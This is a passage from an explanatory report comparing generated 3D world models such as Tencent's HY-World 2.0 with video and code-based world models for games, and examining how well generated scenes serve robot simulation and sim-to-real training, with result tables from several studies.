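Stored scenes cost much less to run than video models, which have to generate new frames for every player. At the speed of the earlier live Code World Model, one H200 would need 3.6 hours to generate a 30-minute session at 24 frames per second. Matrix-Game 4.0 narrows the gap by running on the player's own graphics card, but it uses that card for the whole session.

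**Engine import.** Tencent is right about this too, since none of the video models produces a scene that a game engine can open. Import matters less with the code-based systems, because a program already contains the game's rules and rough shapes, and the generator draws the picture from there. But an artist still can't select a wall in the finished picture and repaint it.

### What each approach does alone

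Only the stored scene lets artists inspect and correct a finished place before release, and lets players visit it without any AI model running. This suits a game in which thousands of people explore the same town.

Of the three approaches, only pure video can show an event nobody has modeled or programmed. In one Hy-Nomas example, the user types an instruction and a robot gripper picks up an apple and puts it on a plate. With code, a person or the coding agent first has to define the apple and what holding it means.

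A system that pairs code with a generator can replay the same race from another camera angle or in another visual style without changing who wins. A stored scene can also be viewed from a new angle, but HY-World 2.0's scenes contain no race to replay. A pure video model would have to generate the race again, and the new version might end differently.

The approaches can also be combined. Invoker-Render accepts simple shaded shapes as one of its proxies, so HY-World 2.0's collision mesh could in principle supply the layout while code moves the characters.

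### From demonstrations to games

The evidence so far consists of demonstrations and proposals. 机器之心 suggests using Code World Model 2.0 to prototype games and plan film shots, and 3DM lists game content among the possible uses of LingBot-World 2.0. Neither names a commercial game made with these models. Tencent has not disclosed whether any of its games use HY-World 2.0.

Research use is better documented. A team led by Saining Xie at New York University built Solaris, a multiplayer world model, on Matrix-Game 2.0, according to 智东西. Nvidia and Zhejiang University based another project on Matrix-Game 3.0.

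The licenses may also be holding studios back. Hy-Nomas has the clearest permission for commercial use, but it is a pure video model, so a studio can't rely on it to keep score. Code World Model 2.0 would suit a game's rules better, but its license is partly non-commercial and it needs data-center hardware.

### Why companies give the weights away

The developers mostly give research as their reason for releasing the models. Tencent says it released Hy-Nomas to support reproducible work, and Robbyant wants individuals, universities and small teams to test and adapt LingBot-World. Two of the three models Robbyant added in September are useful mainly for training other models.

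Commentators see a competitive motive for openness. 幸 argues that it gives Skywork a say in setting the field's standards. Nvidia and Adobe already compare their own models with Skywork's Matrix-Game, which supports this to some extent. 钛媒体 makes a similar argument about a Huawei robot model, saying companies will compete over how many teams build on their platform rather than for the top benchmark score. Build Fast with AI expected outside developers to compress and improve HY-World 2.0 without Tencent having to pay them.

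Non-commercial licenses fit these motives. Researchers can spread Robbyant's methods, while studios still need its permission to sell a game made with the 14B model. Robbyant also offers the model online through a partner, Reactor, along with tools for developers, which gives it a possible source of income. Alibaba did not release the weights for Happy Oyster, so Chinese companies decide on openness for each product rather than following a general policy.

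## Generated worlds in robot simulation

Tencent also proposes HY-World 2.0 for embodied AI, AI that acts through a body such as a robot. Developers often train robots in simulation, where a robot can practice in many rooms at once without breaking anything. A player mostly looks at a scene and walks through it, but a robot may have to pick up a cup or open a drawer, so these objects have to move as real ones would.

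### What a robot needs from a scene

*EmbodiedGen V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a scene "sim-ready" if a physics simulator can use it without manual changes. Most 3D generators, including Tencent's Hunyuan3D, don't meet this standard even for single objects. Their meshes have no real-world size, mass, friction or collision shape, and may have holes.

The table compares HY-World 2.0's scenes with what a simulator needs:

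| Requirement | What HY-World 2.0 supplies | What a developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| True scale | One common scale, not tested in meters | A known length for resizing the scene |
| Collision surfaces | One simplified mesh of the whole scene | Separate shapes for everything that moves |
| Movable objects | None | A separate model of each object |
| Mass and friction | None | Values for everything the robot handles |
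| Working joints | None | Hinges and rails, with their limits |
| Realistic camera images | Splats with fixed colors | The robot's own cameras and changes in lighting |

HY-World 2.0 does best on images and on collisions with things that never move.

### Opening a kitchen drawer

Suppose a developer generates a kitchen and wants a robot to open a drawer in it. The developer uses Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, which combines physics with realistic camera images, according to *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026). The measurements below are made up.

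Importing the kitchen into the simulator should be feasible. In an example from NVIDIA, the developer reconstructs a real scene from 100 photos as splats, exports it in USD, a common file format for 3D scenes, and imports it. *HumanoidVLN* (2026) notes that Isaac Sim 5.1 can display splats on top of collision meshes, and HY-World 2.0 produces both. The robot's camera would then show the kitchen as splats, and the collision mesh would stop the robot's arm at the counter.

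The developer also has to correct the scale. If the counter is 1.2 units high and should be 0.9 meters, the developer has to multiply all dimensions, including the size of each splat, by 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. Otherwise the handle may be out of the robot's reach.

But the drawer still can't open, because it belongs to the same surface as the cabinet. The developer has to cut the drawer's front out of both the splats and the mesh. There is nothing behind the front, because none of the generated pictures showed the inside of the drawer, so the developer also has to model the sides, the bottom and the space inside the cabinet.

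The drawer needs its own collision shape too. Simulators usually build moving objects from convex shapes, which have no hollows. A single convex shape around the drawer would fill it in, so a spoon dropped into it would stop at the rim. Five thin slabs, one for each side and one for the bottom, keep it open. Wang and colleagues use software that automatically divides objects into convex pieces. In their test on 200 objects, a simulated robot lifted 98.6% of them with this step and 96.5% without it.

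Finally, the drawer needs a joint that lets it slide along one line, for example from 0 to 40 centimeters. The force needed to pull it is roughly

force = friction + damping × speed + mass × acceleration

A simulated 4-kilogram drawer with 5 newtons of friction and a damping of 10 newtons per meter per second takes 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 newtons to pull at 0.2 meters per second while accelerating at 0.5 meters per second squared. If the real drawer has 15 newtons of friction, the robot needs 19 newtons, and a grip that worked in simulation may slip. A picture isn't enough to determine the friction, because two drawers that look the same can run on different rails.

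*Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about objects in general. Even if the simulated arm moves exactly like the real one, the object's shape, contact behavior and resistance to turning can determine whether a grasp succeeds.

### What supports Tencent's claim

The *HY-World 2.0* model card says the scenes can be imported directly into Isaac Sim and offer "real physics collision," but it gives no import instructions. The technical report, *HY-World 2.0*, names robot simulation as an application, but its results include no robots, only virtual characters moving through static scenes.

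A stronger test would be to train a policy (the program that turns a robot's camera images into movements) in these scenes and then run it on a real robot, but Tencent reports no such test. The evidence that robots can learn in generated scenes comes from other projects, which build their scenes differently.

### Scenes built around a task

EmbodiedGen V2, an open project led by the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, starts with a task instead of a picture. For a task such as putting fruit on a plate, a language model lists the robot, the room, the table, the objects to handle and a few distractions. Hunyuan3D or another generator makes each object separately. A vision-language model then estimates each object's size, mass and friction from pictures, and software places the objects and lets them settle under simulated gravity.

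Generating a world this way takes about 48 minutes on one RTX 4090 gaming card, with more than half of that time spent on the background. Wang and colleagues inspected 150 worlds and found 83.3% usable without changes. The main faults in the rest were wrong object sizes, damaged shapes and poor placement. The inspection couldn't verify the friction values, because the generated objects have no real counterparts to compare them with.

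*EmbodiedGen* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which GigaAI, the company behind GigaWorld, helped develop. It could already generate objects with moving parts, but its backgrounds were single meshes made from panoramas, so the camera couldn't move far. For large scenes, version 2 instead builds several connected rooms in which every piece of furniture is a separate object.

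Version 2 keeps the simpler backgrounds for tasks at a single table. Wang and colleagues compare this to filming in front of a green screen, because only the objects needed for the task have to be interactive. HY-World 2.0 could plausibly provide the background in such a system, with separately generated objects in front.

AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, relies more on ready-made objects for its simulations. *Genie Sim 3.0* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 5,140 objects that come with collision shapes and mass. A language model writes a program that arranges them, and small changes to the program produce thousands of variations. To copy a real room, AgiBot records it with cameras and a handheld laser scanner, then makes splats for the images and a mesh for the physics. The scanner measures distances directly, while HY-World 2.0 estimates them from pictures.

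AgiBot has since moved closer to Tencent's approach. It added Genie Sim World to *genie sim* in April 2026, according to the changelog. The Robot Report says Genie Sim World generates interactive 3D environments from text or a picture in minutes, with color, depth and lidar data for the robot's sensors.

The company also has a simulator that stores no scene. *Genie Envisioner Sim v2.0* is a video model with 2 billion parameters that uses earlier images and the robot's planned movements to predict what its head and wrist cameras will show. Users don't have to model physical details such as a drawer's rails, but they also can't set the rails' friction.

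### Tests on real robots

The most direct evidence for generated scenes comes from a Horizon Robotics paper, *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a policy that had learned from recordings of real robots and trained it further by reinforcement learning in 100 generated scenes, rewarding it only when it completed the task. The task was always to pick up one object and put it on another. Training took five days on eight GPUs.

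They then tested both versions on a real arm with one webcam. Each version had 10 attempts in each of 12 scenes, for 240 trials in total:

| Result | Before simulation | After simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 21.7% | 75.0% |
| Grasped and lifted the right object | 45.0% | 88.3% |
| Failed through poor execution, such as a dropped object | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Failed by misunderstanding the task | 18.3% | 6.7% |

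The completion rates correspond to 26 and 90 successes out of 120, a difference too large to be due to chance. But the original policy had no simulation training, so this test doesn't show whether generated scenes are better than ones built by hand.

Choi and colleagues compared hand-built and generated training scenes in simulation, using test scenes with objects from Tencent's Hunyuan3D 2.1. A policy trained in three hand-built tabletop scenes succeeded in 38.4% of attempts in the test scenes. Training in three generated scenes raised this to 50.0%, and training in 50 raised it to 63.3%. The policy from the hand-built scenes had succeeded in 96.7% of attempts in those same scenes, so what it learned was mostly specific to them. Generation seems to be useful largely because it can supply many different scenes.

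A second study from the company used EmbodiedGen V2 scenes to teach a robot to stack cubes. Wang and colleagues report that success on the real robot rose from 43.1% to 88.9% over 144 trials.

Neither study required the robot to open anything. Choi and colleagues leave objects with moving parts to future work, mainly because EmbodiedGen can reliably generate only some types of objects.

Starting from real recordings may also be essential. In *WCM* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for robots, a policy trained on 16,800 simulated examples couldn't grasp an object on the real robot. Another policy, trained first on real examples of picking up a carrot, became slightly worse with carrots but much better with other objects after further training in simulation. This suggests simulation is better at broadening a skill the robot already has than at teaching it from scratch.

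#### How much simulated data replaces real data

AgiBot's results put a rough price on the difference between simulated and real data. Yin and colleagues trained the same robot model, π0.5, on different amounts of each and gave every version 50 real trials per task. These are the average scores on four tasks, where 1 is perfect:

| Training data | Average score on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 500 real demonstrations | 0.62 |
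| 500 simulated demonstrations | 0.48 |
| 1,500 simulated demonstrations | 0.78 |

Real data worked better than the same amount of simulated data, but three times as much simulated data worked better than the real data. Using more simulated data can be worthwhile because software can produce demonstrations without a person guiding a robot through each one.

Yin and colleagues later added four tasks and reported an overall average of 0.83 for simulated data and 0.75 for real data. Simulated data's whole advantage comes from the original four tasks. On the new ones, it averaged 0.88 and real data averaged 0.89. One new task was to place a block in a drawer, where simulated data scored 0.85 and real data 0.90. Placing an object in a drawer is easier to simulate than the pull needed to open one.

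#### Training in scenes made of splats

Two other projects used splats made from real places or objects, an approach closer to HY-World 2.0's reconstruction mode. *Demonstration Synthesis from a Single Scan via Gaussian Splatting for Visuomotor Policy* (2026) presents GaussianFactory, which generates training examples from one scan. Policies trained only on these examples had an average success rate of 84.2% in 120 trials on a real arm. The rate was 90% for lifting one object and 75% for picking up and placing two.

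*GASE* (2026) compared object-handling policies trained on 50 examples from splat-based simulation with policies trained on 50 real examples. The simulation-trained policies succeeded on the real robot more than 60% of the time, within 10 percentage points of those trained on real data.

Splats can therefore provide images realistic enough to train a robot. But both projects started from a real scan, so they don't show whether a robot would learn equally well from surfaces that HY-World 2.0 generates.

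#### Testing robots in simulation

A simulator can also help test a policy trained on real data. Yang and colleagues compared real and simulated scores for 22 combinations of robot and task, including folding cloth and handing an object from one hand to the other. They matched each simulated layout to a real one. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by 0.04 on average and by at most 0.11.

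For 14 of the combinations, the researchers also measured the effect of calibrating the simulation against recordings of real movements. The average difference fell from 0.055 to 0.044. Eight combinations improved, five stayed the same and one got worse. The simulation was already close before this step, probably because the researchers had rebuilt each task individually. A kitchen generated from one picture could not be calibrated this way, because it has no real counterpart.

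### Navigation needs less

A robot that only has to navigate a kitchen doesn't need drawers that open. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) turns the fixed layout of a scene into an occupancy grid, a floor map that marks each cell as free or blocked, and plans the robot's route on it. HY-World 2.0 could provide the collision mesh for making such a map and the splats for rendering the camera images.

Scale still matters because the robot has a fixed size. A human player might never notice that a whole scene is 30% too small, but a doorway that should be 80 centimeters wide would be only 56 centimeters wide, and a robot 60 centimeters wide couldn't get through.

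The physics a navigation simulation needs depends on what the developer wants to test. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026) moves a simulated camera platform through buildings and stops it at walls, but lets it go up stairs without having to balance on legs. This tests whether the robot chooses the right route. *HumanoidVLN* gives each of four humanoid robots its own trained walking policy, so a route counts only if that robot can physically follow it. In such a test, a small bump in HY-World 2.0's mesh could trip a robot, though a game character would pass over it smoothly.

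*GASE* also tested navigation on a real robot, and training in the reconstructed scene significantly improved its success rate. The robot did worse in the simulator than in the real building because simulated collisions were stricter. Tencent could run a similar test with WorldMirror 2.0 by reconstructing an office from video, training a robot in the reconstruction and then having it navigate the real office.
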